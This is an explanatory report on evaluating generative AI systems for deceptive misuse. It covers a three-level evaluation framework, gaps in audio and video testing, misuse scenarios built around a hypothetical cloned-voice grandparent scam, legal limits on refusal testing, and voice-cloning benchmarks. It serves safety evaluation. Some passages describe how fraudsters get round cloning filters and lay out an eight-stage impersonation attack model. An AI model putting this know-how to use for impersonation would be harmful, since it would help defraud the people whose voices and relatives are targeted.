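# Evaluating generative AI for deceptive misuse: tests of capability, human interaction and social effects

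## The three levels at which a generative AI system is evaluated

Generative artificial intelligence (AI) is technology that creates content such as text, images, audio and video (European Parliamentary Research Service, 2025). Its core is a model, a program that has learned from large amounts of data to produce such content. Developers usually add filters that block some requests and outputs, and they build a product around the model, such as a chat window or a voice studio. A generative AI system includes the model, the filters and the product. Testers need to distinguish the model from the system because a model that will copy any voice may be part of a product that first checks for the speaker's consent.

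Evaluating a generative AI system for deceptive misuse means finding out how much it helps people deceive one another. Synthetic media are audio, images or video made or altered with AI. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI-generated image that spread on Twitter and led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon. There had been no explosion, but the US stock market dipped briefly.

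A deepfake usually means synthetic media that shows a real person saying or doing something they did not say or do. The word dates from November 2017, when a Reddit user posted fabricated intimate content made by swapping faces. *What Exactly is a Deepfake?* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2025) reviewed 826 academic papers and found a stated or implied definition in 659. About 95% of those described one person's identity transferred onto another, and only 6% covered wholly invented people. European law is broader. The wording in *AI Act Documents* covers content that resembles existing "persons, objects, places, entities or events" and would falsely appear authentic, so the Pentagon image would seem to count as a deepfake there, although it showed no real person. The narrower sense is more useful for impersonation. The audio form of a deepfake in this sense is the voice clone, synthetic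 speech that sounds like a particular real person.

Deceptive impersonation means passing oneself off as someone else, real or invented, or passing a machine off as human, in order to mislead. *From AI-Generated Content to Agentic Action* (2026) describes a case from January 2024 in which fraudsters staged a video conference with AI-generated participants and obtained transfers of $25 million from the engineering firm Arup. Impersonation can also be done without a deepfake, as when a romance fraudster has a chatbot write love letters from an imaginary army surgeon. Some deepfakes are not deceptive, such as a museum's animated portrait of a historical figure that is labelled as a deepfake.

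Misuse is harm that a person causes on purpose with an AI system, as opposed to harm from the system's own errors. Li, Bickersteth and colleagues (2025) examined 499 publicly reported incidents in *A Closer Look at the Existing Risks of Generative AI* and found both kinds. In some, a chatbot invented information and somebody presented it in court without checking, which was careless but not meant to deceive. Malicious use, their term for misuse, contributed to 198 of the incidents, more than any other cause.

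A hypothetical phone call illustrates several of these terms. A fraudster clones a young woman's voice from a short clip of a video she posted, then uses it to call her grandfather and ask for $2,000 by that night. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes similar real cases, in which ordinary people sent money to impostors posing as a loved one.

### From faulty parts to interacting parts

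An engineer could inspect each system involved in that call separately and find no fault. The cloning system copies the voice accurately, the telephone network connects the two parties, and the bank carries out a transfer that its customer has authorised.

Safety engineers faced this problem long before generative AI. Their older method, developed in industries that handled hazardous materials under tightly controlled conditions, was to assess how each component could fail and treat the combined results as an assessment of the whole system. Nancy Leveson, whose 2012 work on system safety Weidinger and colleagues build on, argued that this method fails where software and people interact with a great deal of freedom. Harm can then arise from interactions between the parts, even if every part works as intended.

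In October 2023, Weidinger and colleagues at Google DeepMind applied this argument to generative AI. They call AI systems sociotechnical because they take both people and machines to work, so testing the machine alone misses some of what determines whether anyone is harmed. Their framework sorts evaluations into three levels (they say "layers") by what the evaluator examines: the system's capability, human interaction with it, and its systemic impact.

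At the capability level, the evaluator examines the system and its technical parts, including training data, filters and especially outputs. For the phone call, the evaluator might give the system short recordings from volunteers, ask it to speak the plea for money in their voices, and count how often it complies and how often the result resembles the volunteer. Suppose it produces a usable clone in 90 of 100 attempts (this and all later figures for the call are invented). The developer would then know something about the system's ability to clone voices, but almost nothing about how the grandfather would respond to the call.

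The human interaction level concerns what happens when people use the system or meet its outputs. Meeting the outputs matters more for deception, because the person deceived is usually not a user. The grandfather, for example, has never opened the product. The evaluator might recruit older adults who have agreed to receive staged calls at some point in the following months, and record how many try to send the money. Say 10 of 200 do so when they hear a clone of a relative, and 6 of 200 when an actor plays the relative without any AI. The clone then accounts for 4 of the 10, unless the difference is due to chance, which it may well be with numbers this small. The evaluator can also study the fraudster's side by watching how much trouble a novice has in getting a usable clone out of the product, which Weidinger and colleagues call friction.

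Systemic impact means the effect on institutions, markets, society and the natural environment. The damage done by the calls depends on how many calls fraudsters make and how banks respond. If fraudsters make 100,000 calls a year, 5% of the people called try to pay, and banks stop half of the payments, then 2,500 payments of $2,000 go through, a loss of $5 million. If banks stop nine payments in ten, the loss falls to $1 million, although the system's capability has not changed. Other systemic effects do not show up in any single call. Once people know that convincing fakes exist, someone caught on a genuine recording can dismiss it as AI-generated, an advantage known as the liar's dividend.

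A system can score high at one level and low at the next, or the reverse. For example, a mediocre voice clone could do a lot of harm if making a million calls cost nothing. Weidinger and colleagues therefore recommend defining a risk separately at each level, with its own observable measure, before judging whether the result is safe enough. They point out that this last step is a value judgement, because measurement can't settle how much deception is acceptable.

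The levels differ in how much context the evaluator takes into account. Weidinger and colleagues reject the idea that they form a sequence, in which a developer tests first the model, then its users, then society, or a ranking with society at the top. Work at all three levels can go on at the same time. For example, before a voice-cloning system exists, a team can study how urgent pleas affect people's judgement or add up the losses from older kinds of phone fraud.

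The boundaries between the levels are also gradual. Red teaming, in which people or programs try to make a system misbehave, is a capability test if the evaluator looks at the system's output, and a human interaction test if the evaluator looks at how hard the tester had to work. There are feedback loops too, for example when the opinions of the people who label training data influence what the system later produces.

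Weidinger and colleagues list methods for each level, and *Evaluating social and ethical risks from generative AI* (Weidinger and Isaac, 2023) names the parties best placed to use them. A benchmark, in the first row, is a fixed set of test inputs with a rule for scoring the outputs.

| Level | Methods | Best placed to evaluate |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Human rating of outputs, benchmarks, adversarial testing | Developers of the model |
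| Human interaction | Behavioural experiments, user research, monitoring of actual use | Developers of applications, designated public authorities |
| Systemic impact | Staged release and pilot studies, impact assessments, forecasts and simulations | Governments and other public stakeholders |

### Where evaluators had looked by 2023

Weidinger and colleagues collected the safety evaluations that they and their reviewers knew of up to 10 October 2023, keeping only those that had been applied to a generative AI system. Capability evaluations made up 85.6% of the collection, human interaction 9.1% and systemic impact 5.3%. About three quarters of the evaluations tested text. Four tested audio and none tested video. Evaluations of harmful video existed, but nobody had published results from running one on a generative system.

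These percentages give a small benchmark the same weight as a long field study, so they show where evaluators had looked but little about how well they had looked. The collection also depended on what the team happened to know.

*Gaps in the Safety Evaluation of Generative AI* (Rauh, Marchal and colleagues, 2024), by largely the same team, corrected the second weakness with a systematic search of academic databases, policy organisations' websites and developers' documentation up to 15 December 2023. The resulting set had more than 200 evaluations, but still only four for audio and none for video. The paper also listed malicious use among the risk areas with especially thin coverage.

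One proposed explanation for the current mix of evaluations is that text systems reached the public first, so researchers tested them first. Another is that outsiders can query a commercial model through its public interface but cannot inspect its training data or filters. A third is that AI practitioners like automated benchmarks, which they know how to build.

Both papers discuss transcribing speech and running existing text tests on the transcript as a stopgap. Rauh and colleagues concede that this fails for voice clones. A transcript of the phone call would read as an ordinary request for help from a granddaughter, because it leaves out the voice, which is the harmful part.

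### What has changed since

The gap in video evaluation has closed, but only at the capability level. Benchmarks for text-to-video systems began to appear in 2024, and *SafeGen-Bench* (2026) extended the work to systems that start from a user's image. In *Multi2AV-Safety*, Jiang, Miao and colleagues (2026) built 11,024 harmful requests covering every combination of text, images, audio and video. They tested four systems that generate video with sound, and three experts judged all 32,592 outputs. Seedance 2.0, a commercial system with its own safeguards, produced the harmful content for 34% of the requests, while the openly available LTX-2 did so for 92% of those it received.

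Those rates are high, but they come from experts rating videos. Jiang and colleagues did not test whether viewers would believe the videos or act on them. None of their harm categories (violence, sexual content, illegal activities, hate, politically sensitive material) is specific to impersonation.

It is unclear whether the balance between the levels has shifted, because nobody appears to have repeated the 2023 count by level. The closest later survey, *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?* (Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025), scored 186 reports that developers issued with their models and 248 sources from after release, most of them by outsiders. Scores ranged from 0, for no evaluation reported, to 3, for a description detailed enough to understand the evaluation in context. Developers' reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64.

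That large gap is in how fully people describe their evaluations, not in how sound the evaluations are. Fraud and impersonation were not among the seven subjects scored. Reuel and colleagues also deliberately left out effects on people and society, reasoning that these depend on how someone deploys the model. Their survey therefore mostly covered capability, even though its subject was social impact.

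Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* and found that 81% test only for risks their makers had defined in advance. In 79%, the main or only result is the proportion of passes and failures. Yu and colleagues object that researchers treat this rate as a measure of harm in the world, although halving a system's toxicity score need not halve the harm it does. *Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* (October 2026) still describes capability benchmarks as the dominant standard.

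Some evaluations now go beyond testing the model alone. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* lists experiments on whether AI systems can change people's beliefs and behaviour, one of them with 2,190 participants. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has run a pilot, ARIA, that combines model testing with red teaming and field testing. The imbalance of 2023 probably persists, but 85.6% is a historical figure, not a current one.

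This imbalance is a particular problem for deception. Li and colleagues sorted the causes of their 499 incidents into the same three levels and placed malicious use largely at the level of human interaction. Most of the incidents harmed people who had never used the system. They conclude that capability evaluations mainly protect a system's users, and that protecting everyone else requires human interaction evaluations and probably more. Audio systems were behind 49 of the incidents and video systems behind 76, but the 2023 surveys had found only four evaluations for the two media combined.

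The incident counts are rough. Li and colleagues warn that public databases favour sensational cases, such as deepfakes, and miss harms that build up slowly. Assigning malicious use to a single level is also a simplification, since a system that refused to clone the granddaughter's voice would have stopped that attempt at the capability level. Still, with dozens of reported incidents per medium, low risk cannot explain why evaluators had skipped audio and video.

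### A scheme with two parts

Evaluation can also be divided into two parts, as Solaiman, Talat and colleagues had already proposed in June 2023. They kept this division in *Evaluating the Social Impact of Generative AI Systems*, a chapter in an Oxford University Press handbook published in December 2025. The first part is the base system, meaning a model and its components before anyone has chosen an application. It has seven categories: bias and stereotypes, cultural values and sensitive content, disparate performance, privacy, financial costs, environmental costs, and the labour of people who prepare data and moderate content. The second part, people and society, has five: trustworthiness and autonomy; inequality, marginalization and violence; concentration of authority; labour and creativity; and ecosystem and environment.

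The main point of both schemes is that testing a system in isolation is not enough, but they divide evaluations differently. Solaiman and colleagues sort them by whether they require a social context, and put every evaluation that requires one in the second part. That part would include both an experiment on whether 200 people fall for a cloned voice and a study of national fraud losses.

That division is reasonable for auditing a model's overall footprint, and its base-system list covers costs and labour more specifically than Google DeepMind's capability level does. It is less convenient for deceptive misuse, because none of the seven base categories is about deliberate deception and the second part merges two questions with different answers: whether a person believes the caller and whether a bank stops the payment. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models*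 (2026) also moves from model outputs to the societal level, so the general progression seems to be widely accepted, although the number of steps varies.

### Can anyone measure society before release?

At the systemic level, evaluators cannot measure a system's effects on society until after its release, which is too late to inform the decision to release it. Weidinger and colleagues accept that a system's direct impacts may not be known until after deployment, but they argue that evaluators can still learn something in advance from forecasts and from comparable technologies. A developer can also release a system in stages and observe its effects at each stage.

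They add that measuring effects on society is not the developer's job alone. Governments, civic groups and other outside parties know their own fields and have access to public data, while application developers can see how customers use the product. In the phone call example, the company behind the cloning system sees only the request for the clone, and the bank sees only the transfer.

Weidinger and colleagues apply a dilemma about timing from the technology scholar David Collingridge. Early evaluation has the most power to change a technology's direction but the least information to go on, and the reverse is true of late evaluation. The dilemma is somewhat less severe for software because developers can update it after release. Evaluation should therefore be repeated, and *Toward an Evaluation Science for Generative AI Systems* (2025) similarly draws on safety engineering to recommend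 anticipating failures before deployment and monitoring incidents afterward.

The reply rebuts the claim that nothing can be measured in advance, but it is less convincing about how good the measurements will be. A forecast of the harm from cloned-voice calls would naturally start from the losses caused by the older scam in which a human caller pretends to be a grandchild in trouble. But fraud victims often keep quiet out of embarrassment, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that systematic data on the frequency and severity of AI-enabled crime is limited, so a forecast based on these records would have the same gaps.

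One problem with shared responsibility is that nobody in particular has to act. Li and colleagues observe that the people harmed are mostly not the developer's customers and can seek redress only slowly and indirectly, so developers have little reason to evaluate beyond the capability level unless an outside body rewards or compels it. One developer's representative anonymously told Reuel and colleagues that social impact evaluations in general often run only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us."

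## Defining the misuse to be tested

The worry that people could use a voice-cloning product to make deepfakes is reasonable, but nobody can test it in that form because no result could count against it. If the product makes a good clone, the worry looks justified. If it refuses, somebody might still find a way round the refusal, and if the clone is poor, an anxious enough listener might still believe it.

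To make the worry testable, the evaluator writes a misuse scenario: a description of who deceives whom, through what medium, to obtain what action, and when the attempt has succeeded. The evaluator also decides in advance which result would count against the worry. For the cloned-voice call, that could be a finding that the clone raises the share of people who try to pay by less than one percentage point over a human impostor. (This threshold is invented.)

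A threshold also helps the evaluator see whether a test is large enough. In the invented experiment with two groups of 200 people, 5% tried to pay after hearing a clone and 3% after hearing an actor. The 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true differences that fit the data, runs from −2 to +6 percentage points, so the clone could make no difference or do a lot of harm. The evaluator would need about 1,500 people in each group for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference between 5% and 3%.

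### Filling in the fields

A scenario of this kind has seven fields. For the call, the entries might look like this.

| Field | Entry for the cloned-voice call (invented) |
|---|---|
| Deceiver and skill | A stranger working alone, with no experience of audio editing, a $20 subscription to a cloning product and one evening to spend |
| Target | The 78-year-old grandfather of a woman who has posted videos of herself speaking |
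| Medium | A live phone call from an unknown number, in the granddaughter's cloned voice |
| Requested action | A bank transfer of $2,000 to an account he has never paid before |
| Decision point | The six hours between the call and midnight, in which he can pay, refuse or ring his granddaughter |
| Criterion of success | He instructs his bank to send the full amount before midnight |
| Comparison | An actor tells the same story over the phone, without any AI |

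The deceiver's skill determines who should do the testing. Experienced audio engineers might make a usable voice clone with a tool that a novice could not get to work. To test what a novice could do, the evaluator therefore has to recruit novices or limit the engineers to the novice's budget and single evening.

The entry for the target should cover the target's relationship to the person being impersonated as well as the target's age. A grandfather who talks to his granddaughter every day knows her voice well and probably knows where she is that evening, so he has more information for judging whether a call is really from her than one who hears from her twice a year. An evaluator would learn little about either man from an experiment in which students listen to strangers' voices.

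A live call is technically harder to fake than a voicemail because the cloned voice has to answer questions without a noticeable delay. But a fraudster can avoid most of the difficulty by playing ten seconds of the granddaughter crying and then handing the phone to an accomplice who poses as her lawyer. That is a different scenario, which requires a much weaker cloning system.

The requested action should be specific because people may have different reasons for handing over a small sum, sharing a password or making a bank transfer. For the decision point, *Synthetic Trust Attacks* (Ashraf, 2026) uses the term "decision compression" to describe tactics that reduce the time and the channels a target has for checking a story. For example, the caller might say that her phone is broken and beg her grandfather not to tell her parents. Neither line needs AI, so the actor in the comparison has to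 use the same lines.

It helps to give the time limit in hours. Ashraf's form for recording incidents has four values for the time a victim had: immediate, compressed, same-day and multi-day. The only case coded so far is entered as "compressed" with "same-day" in brackets, so the categories evidently overlap.

Success could mean that the grandfather stays on the line, promises to pay, instructs his bank to pay or loses the money. Each definition gives a different success rate, and the last also depends on what the bank does, not only on the clone. The table's criterion, an attempted payment, suits the human interaction level, but the capability and social effects levels need their own criteria.

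People are most likely to leave out the comparison field, but a result of 5% is hard to interpret without it. Uplift is how much a system changes a deceiver's results compared with the tools available without it. Compared with the actor, the clone has an uplift of two percentage points. If a free cloning tool already on the internet also gets 5% of people to pay, the new product has no uplift over that tool.

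The right comparison depends on the decision. A developer who wants to know what one more product would add can reasonably compare it with the tools fraudsters already have. But every developer can make the same comparison and find no cause for concern, while cloned-voice fraud overall keeps growing. A regulator who wants to know how voice cloning has affected fraud needs a comparison without AI. Reporting both comparisons requires one extra group of participants, which seems worthwhile.

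### Choosing scenarios from evidence

Testers cannot try every combination of entries, but they can start by using records of past misuse to choose among them. Marchal, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Generative AI Misuse*, collected 191 cases from January 2023 to March 2024, using news reports, blogs and social media. Two researchers independently identified the tactics in each report, then resolved their disagreements by discussion.

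In nearly nine cases out of ten, people exploited what the systems could already do. The remaining cases were attacks on the systems themselves, and almost all of those were research demonstrations. The table shows the six most common tactics and how often the team linked each with a medium. A single case could involve several tactics.

| Tactic | Image | Text | Audio | Video | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
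| Impersonation of a real person | 4 | 3 | 28 | 21 | 56 |
| Sockpuppeting (invented personas) | 17 | 18 | 7 | 6 | 48 |
| Scaling and amplifying content | 15 | 24 | 4 | 1 | 44 |
| Falsifying evidence | 16 | 12 | 4 | 2 | 34 |
| Intimate images without consent | 11 | 1 | 1 | 11 | 24 |
| Appropriated likeness | 12 | 4 | 2 | 2 | 20 |

Marchal and colleagues define impersonation narrowly, as taking on a real person's identity and acting on their behalf in real time. They classify a still picture of a celebrity in a place the celebrity never visited as appropriated likeness. In a broader sense, deceptive impersonation also includes sockpuppeting, so a tester who used the narrow definition would leave out a romance fraudster posing as an invented army surgeon.

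Several of these results support the cloned-voice call as a scenario. Half of the impersonation entries involved audio. Scams and fraud accounted for 18% of the tactics counted, behind opinion manipulation (27%) and making money from products and services (21%). Impersonation was the tactic in 22 of the 45 fraud entries. Most cases needed little technical expertise, which is a reason to make the deceiver a novice.

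The sample is old and came from public reporting. Marchal and colleagues acknowledge that covert operations may go unreported and that impersonation may attract more press attention than other tactics. Public figures were especially common in their impersonation cases, whereas the granddaughter is a private person.

Newer work on synthetic voices partly fills that gap. *V.O.I.C.E (Voice, Ownership, Identity, Control, Expression)* (Sharma, Krishnagiri and colleagues, 2026) combined 569 incidents from four databases with 2,221 Reddit posts and comments and 1,067 reports from 187 people in the United States. The victims were members of the general public in 235 of the incidents, high-profile individuals in 150, celebrities in 112 and voice actors in 61.

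The team identified 82 specific risks and grouped them into six categories, such as failures of voice authentication and psychological harm. The six pathways they describe from a voice to a harm are probably more useful for writing scenarios. The first, direct impersonation, includes phone calls from impostors posing as family members to get money, much like the call to the grandfather.

The incidents also suggest other entries for the same fields. Some fraudsters make scam calls just to record the voice of the person who answers, so a woman who has never posted a video can still have her voice cloned, though from poorer audio. In another scheme, criminals posing as Chinese police coerced members of the Chinese community in the US, particularly students, into round-the-clock video and audio monitoring and then extorted money from them. In a third, an impostor held a live video call with the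 US senator Ben Cardin, posing as Dmytro Kuleba, a Ukrainian diplomatic contact he knew, and raised suspicion only by asking politically charged questions. The caller seems to have wanted information, so a transfer of money would be the wrong criterion of success in that case.

These counts do not show how common each kind of misuse is, and Sharma and colleagues do not claim that they do. More than half of the people who sent in reports (96 of 187) were voice actors, and some described incidents they feared or suspected.

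Ashraf offers a structure for turning incidents into scenarios. In a synthetic trust attack, as Ashraf defines it, someone uses generative AI to manufacture signs of trustworthiness and leave the victim little time to check them, in order to obtain a payment, a password or sensitive data. The model has eight stages:

1. Collecting information about the target.
2. Reconstructing the manner of the person to be imitated.
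3. Synthesising the voice or face.
4. Arranging the channels, for example an email followed by a video call.
5. Triggering emotions such as fear or deference to authority.
6. Compressing the decision.
7. Extracting the payment or information.
8. Exploiting the success, for instance by hiding the money or asking again.

A test of voice cloning covers only the third stage. Ashraf's incident form covers more of the chain, with entries for the identity imitated, the sequence of channels, the requested action, any attempt at verification and the loss. A tester could copy most of these into a scenario. But the form is a template that Ashraf has filled in only for the Arup fraud, in which the deceivers moved from email to a video conference to messaging. That case is weak evidence about the grandfather's, because he gets one phone call and has no colleagues on the line to reassure him.

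Ashraf also proposes hypotheses that results could contradict. One, not yet tested, is that victims have less time to decide when the deceiver switches channels at least twice. Ashraf would test this with a rank correlation, which measures how consistently two quantities rise together (up to 1) or move in opposite directions (down to −1), and would look for a value below −0.3.

Records of misuse contain few failed attempts, because a scam call rarely makes the news if the target hangs up, and they cannot contain misuse that has only just become possible. Better counting would not close either gap. Interviews with scam-compound insiders can help with the first. For the second, testers have to add some scenarios based on what new systems can do, and accept that they will have less evidence for these.

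### A scenario that is too narrow

If a test follows the reported cases too literally, a product can pass it without protecting anyone. Because public figures are prominent in those cases, a tester might upload recordings of 20 well-known politicians, ask a cloning product to make each of them beg for $2,000, and count the refusals. The product could pass by refusing all 20 requests.

A voice-cloning system that blocks every test request to imitate a politician may still offer no protection against a fraudster who clones a granddaughter's voice to get $2,000 from her grandfather. The system may only check for famous voices, and hers would not be on the list. Or a filter may have reacted to the sum of money, which the fraudster can get round by having the clone say only "Grandpa, it's me, something's happened" and leaving an accomplice to ask for the $2,000.

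A better test keeps the features that make the call harmful and varies whatever the fraudster could easily change. Here the fixed part is the use of a real person's voice, cloned without permission, to plead with a relative. The evaluator could vary the speaker, the wording, the language and the quality of the recording. Fifty volunteers, ten scripts and three recording qualities would give 1,500 requests. If the product refuses one script every time and accepts the other nine, the refusals show only that a filter reacts to certain wording.

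### Testing the model, the product or the open weights

The same scenario can give different results depending on which parts of the system the evaluator tests. Testing the bare model, without filters or account checks, shows what a fraudster could obtain if every safeguard failed, but it can make a well-protected product look dangerous. Outsiders usually cannot run this test on a commercial system.

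Testing the finished product comes closest to what a novice with a $20 subscription would experience. However, a good result may depend on a single filter, which the developer could change or a user could learn to bypass. Testing one product also doesn't account for fraudsters who try another when the first refuses.

Testing both the product and the bare model is more informative than testing either alone. In the hypothetical capability test, the product delivered a usable clone in 90 of 100 attempts. If the bare model delivered one in 95, the safeguards would be stopping almost nothing, and the developer could not have learned that from testing the product alone.

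A third option is to connect the voice-cloning model to other tools, such as a language model that writes the replies and a phone line. This is closer to a complete attack, and it is necessary if the scenario involves a machine that holds the conversation by itself. However, the attack may then fail because the testers connected the tools badly, or succeed more because of the language model than the cloned voice.

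Once a developer publishes a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), anyone with suitable hardware can run the model and alter it. A consent check on a website does not protect anyone from a fraudster who runs a copy on a laptop. Sharma and colleagues mention two openly available speech libraries that people run on their own computers, Coqui TTS and Tortoise-TTS, alongside commercial services such as ElevenLabs.

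An evaluator of an open model should test it as downloaded, then retrain it in the ways a deceiver plausibly would and test it again. The British government's factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, published in May 2026, describes offenders who train off-the-shelf image models on abuse imagery, or on the likeness of a specific child, and sell the results. Testing a retrained model still gives only a lower bound on what the model can be made to do, because somebody else may retrain it better.

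Incident records are of limited help with this choice because the technology was unknown in most of the incidents that Sharma and colleagues analysed. For the call to the grandfather, the deceiver field specifies a novice with a subscription, so evaluators should test the product first. They would start with the open weights if the deceiver were skilled.

### Permission to run the test

The person whose voice is cloned for the test call has to agree to it. The agreement should cover what the clone will say, who will hear it and when the testers will delete it. In *Is This Real?* (2026), the law firm Wiley Rein reports that more and more US states impose civil and criminal liability for certain AI-generated content that replicates a person's identity, likeness or voice. An older doctrine, the right of publicity, protects people against unauthorised commercial use of their name, likeness or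 voice. An internal safety test may not count as commercial use, but getting consent mostly avoids the question.

A volunteer's consent can spoil a test of voice-cloning fraud. Some products might ask the speaker to read out a phrase to prove that they agree to be cloned. If the volunteer reads it, the test shows only that the product works for honest customers. The volunteer should therefore agree to the experiment but not help the tester pass the product's own check, because a person impersonated by a fraudster would not help either.

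Some content is illegal to generate even if everyone involved in the test agrees. The clearest case is child sexual abuse imagery, which is relevant to deceptive misuse because offenders use AI-generated imagery to groom and blackmail children, according to the factsheet. Under UK law it is illegal to create, possess or distribute such images, including AI-generated ones. In an ordinary refusal test, the tester sends a request that the system should refuse, so if the safeguard fails, the tester may have created an illegal image. The Home Office, in its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), accepted that the law blocked companies from such testing or exposed them to significant legal risk, so developers could not find out when their safeguards failed.

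The *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, which became law on 29 April 2026, makes it an offence to adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply an image generator optimised for child sexual abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. It also contains a "technology testing defence", under which the Secretary of State can permit organisations to test. In the Home Office's November 2025 design, the defence covers tests of whether a technology can create child abuse material, extreme pornography or non-consensual intimate images. Hanson (2025), the responsible minister, wrote in *Letter from Lord Hanson to Lord Davies detailing government amendments* that the defence applies across the UK and extends to advice on grooming.

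The Act lets developers test only after the Secretary of State has made regulations, which Parliament must approve in draft, and has then authorised the particular tester. An authorisation can carry conditions and fees, and the Secretary of State can suspend or withdraw it. The regulations may make breaching a condition a crime punishable by a fine. The factsheet mentions separate defences to the image-generator offence for the intelligence agencies and Ofcom, the communications regulator. Any other organisation should assume that the testing is unlawful until it has an authorisation under regulations in force.

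Fake intimate images of adults require similar care. Section 99 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, in force since 29 June 2026, creates a separate offence concerning generators of such images.

A British authorisation is a defence to British offences, so it does not settle what the same company may do in the United States. The two countries' laws on this material differ, and Gullon-Scott (2026) argues in *Why A US Ruling On AI Child Abuse Images Would Not Survive* that a US ruling on AI-generated abuse images would not stand in Britain. A developer with testers in both countries needs legal clearance in each, and a permissive ruling on one charge does not mean that testing is legally safe.

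A tester without authorisation may still be able to examine part of the system. For example, the developer can disconnect the image generator, send written requests to the filter in front of it and count how many get through. This measures how well the filter recognises prohibited requests, but it cannot show whether the model would have produced illegal images from those that got through, or from innocent-looking requests that no filter would be expected to stop.

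## Measuring what a model can produce in text, voice, image and video

With filters and refusals removed, an evaluator can measure a model's ability to deceive, which has three parts. Realism is whether the output passes for a genuine recording, photograph or message. Likeness is whether it resembles a particular person. Control over content is whether it contains the words, emotions or actions the user asked for. In the cloned-voice call, a clip could sound human but not like the granddaughter, or sound like her but garble the sum.

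Separate averages for the three properties may not show how many clips a fraudster could use. If 90% of clips pass each test (an invented figure), the share that pass all three could range from 70% to 90%, depending on how much the failures overlap. It is better to score every clip on all three properties and count those that pass all of them.

### Turning a voice into numbers

Software measures likeness between voices with a speaker embedding, a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a recording. Developers train the network on recordings of many people until two recordings of the same person give similar lists and recordings of different people give dissimilar ones. Cosine similarity then compares two lists, a and b:

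cos(a, b) = (a₁b₁ + a₂b₂ + … + aₙbₙ) / (‖a‖ × ‖b‖)

Here ‖a‖ is the length of a, the square root of the sum of its squared numbers. The result lies between −1 and 1, and a higher value means more similar voices. Real embeddings have many numbers, but this invented example uses two. The granddaughter's voice is (3, 4), her clone's is (4, 3) and a stranger's is (5, 0), so each has length 5. The clone's similarity to her is (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96, and the stranger's is 15 / 25 = 0.60.

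A speaker verifier, such as the software a bank might use to recognise customers by voice, needs a threshold score to determine whether two recordings come from the same person. The next table applies three thresholds to 15 invented scores.

| Pair of recordings | Similarity scores | Accepted at 0.35 | Accepted at 0.40 | Accepted at 0.55 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same person twice | 0.72, 0.65, 0.58, 0.49, 0.31 | 4 of 5 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
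| Two different people | 0.38, 0.22, 0.15, 0.09, 0.02 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
| A person and their clone | 0.61, 0.52, 0.44, 0.36, 0.28 | 4 of 5 | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

At a threshold of 0.35, the verifier wrongly rejects one genuine pair in five and wrongly accepts one pair of strangers in five. Because these two rates match, the verifier's equal error rate is 20%. This rate measures how well the verifier tells people apart and doesn't include clones, four of the five of which pass at the same threshold. Raising the threshold to 0.55 lets only one clone through, but the verifier then rejects two genuine pairs in five.

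Researchers also use the equal error rate to evaluate detectors, programs that try to tell real recordings from synthetic ones. For a detector, it is the error rate at the threshold where the share of real recordings flagged as fake equals the share of fakes missed. Guessing would give 50%.

The usual measure of control is the word error rate. A speech recogniser transcribes the clip, and the evaluator divides the number of substituted, missing and inserted words by the number of words in the script. Suppose the script is "Grandpa, I need two thousand dollars by tonight" and the transcript is "Grandpa, I need ten thousand dollars tonight". The wrong sum and the missing "by" count equally, as two errors in eight words, which gives a rate of 25%. *Position* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2026), a critique of how researchers evaluate synthetic speech, objects that the measure ignores whether the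 key information survives.

The standard measure of realism in synthetic speech is the mean opinion score, the average of listeners' ratings from 1 to 5. Hiring listeners is expensive, so large benchmarks often use software that predicts their ratings. Yang and colleagues warn that human ratings bunch near the top of the scale as synthetic speech improves, and that scores from separate studies are not comparable. Testing whether listeners can tell a cloned voice from a real one requires a different experiment.

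### What the voice benchmarks found

*RVCBench* (Jin, Liao and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 open voice-cloning models on 14,370 items based on 204 speakers. Each model received a reference recording and a text to speak in that voice. Some items were clean and short, while others had background noise, very long texts or scripts from real scam robocalls. The results below are for four of the models on clean English recordings. Software predicted the naturalness ratings.

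| Model | Naturalness (1 to 5) | Mean similarity | Clips accepted by the verifier | Word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-TTS | 4.39 | 0.61 | 97% | 5% |
| StyleTTS2 | 4.30 | 0.23 | 39% | 5% |
| OZSpeech | 3.21 | 0.39 | 84% | 6% |
| MOSS-TTSD v0.7 | 4.10 | 0.49 | 88% | 38% |

StyleTTS2 sounds natural and gets the words right, but its speech usually fails verification as the target speaker. It is therefore poorly suited to impersonating the granddaughter, though it works well for voicing an invented person. OZSpeech has the opposite strengths and weaknesses, and MOSS-TTSD makes more than one word error for every three words of script. Qwen3-TTS does well on every measure in the table.

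The models were less good at controlling emotion. Jin and colleagues used Google's Gemini 3 Flash to score how well each clip's delivery matched the emotion in its text. Scores were lower for scam scripts than for ordinary sentences, although scam scripts tend to carry stronger emotion. In a small pilot, human ratings followed the same pattern, averaging 1.83 out of 3 for the clips that Gemini had scored higher and 1.58 for the rest. That gap is modest, so it offers only limited support for a judgement about how well a model can plead.

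They calculated margins of error by resampling speakers rather than clips, because 100 clips of one voice are not 100 independent tests. An evaluator who makes 1,500 requests with 50 volunteers' voices should likewise treat the sample as 50 voices.

*Benchmarking Fake Voice Detection in the Fake Voice Generation Arms Race* (Mao, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how well generated speech evades eight detectors. Earlier studies usually pooled fakes from many sources, but this one tested every generator against every detector separately. The paper reports 17 generators but lists 15. Nine of those listed are vocoders, which here only rebuilt existing recordings. The other six turn text into speech, and only three of them can copy a voice from a short sample.

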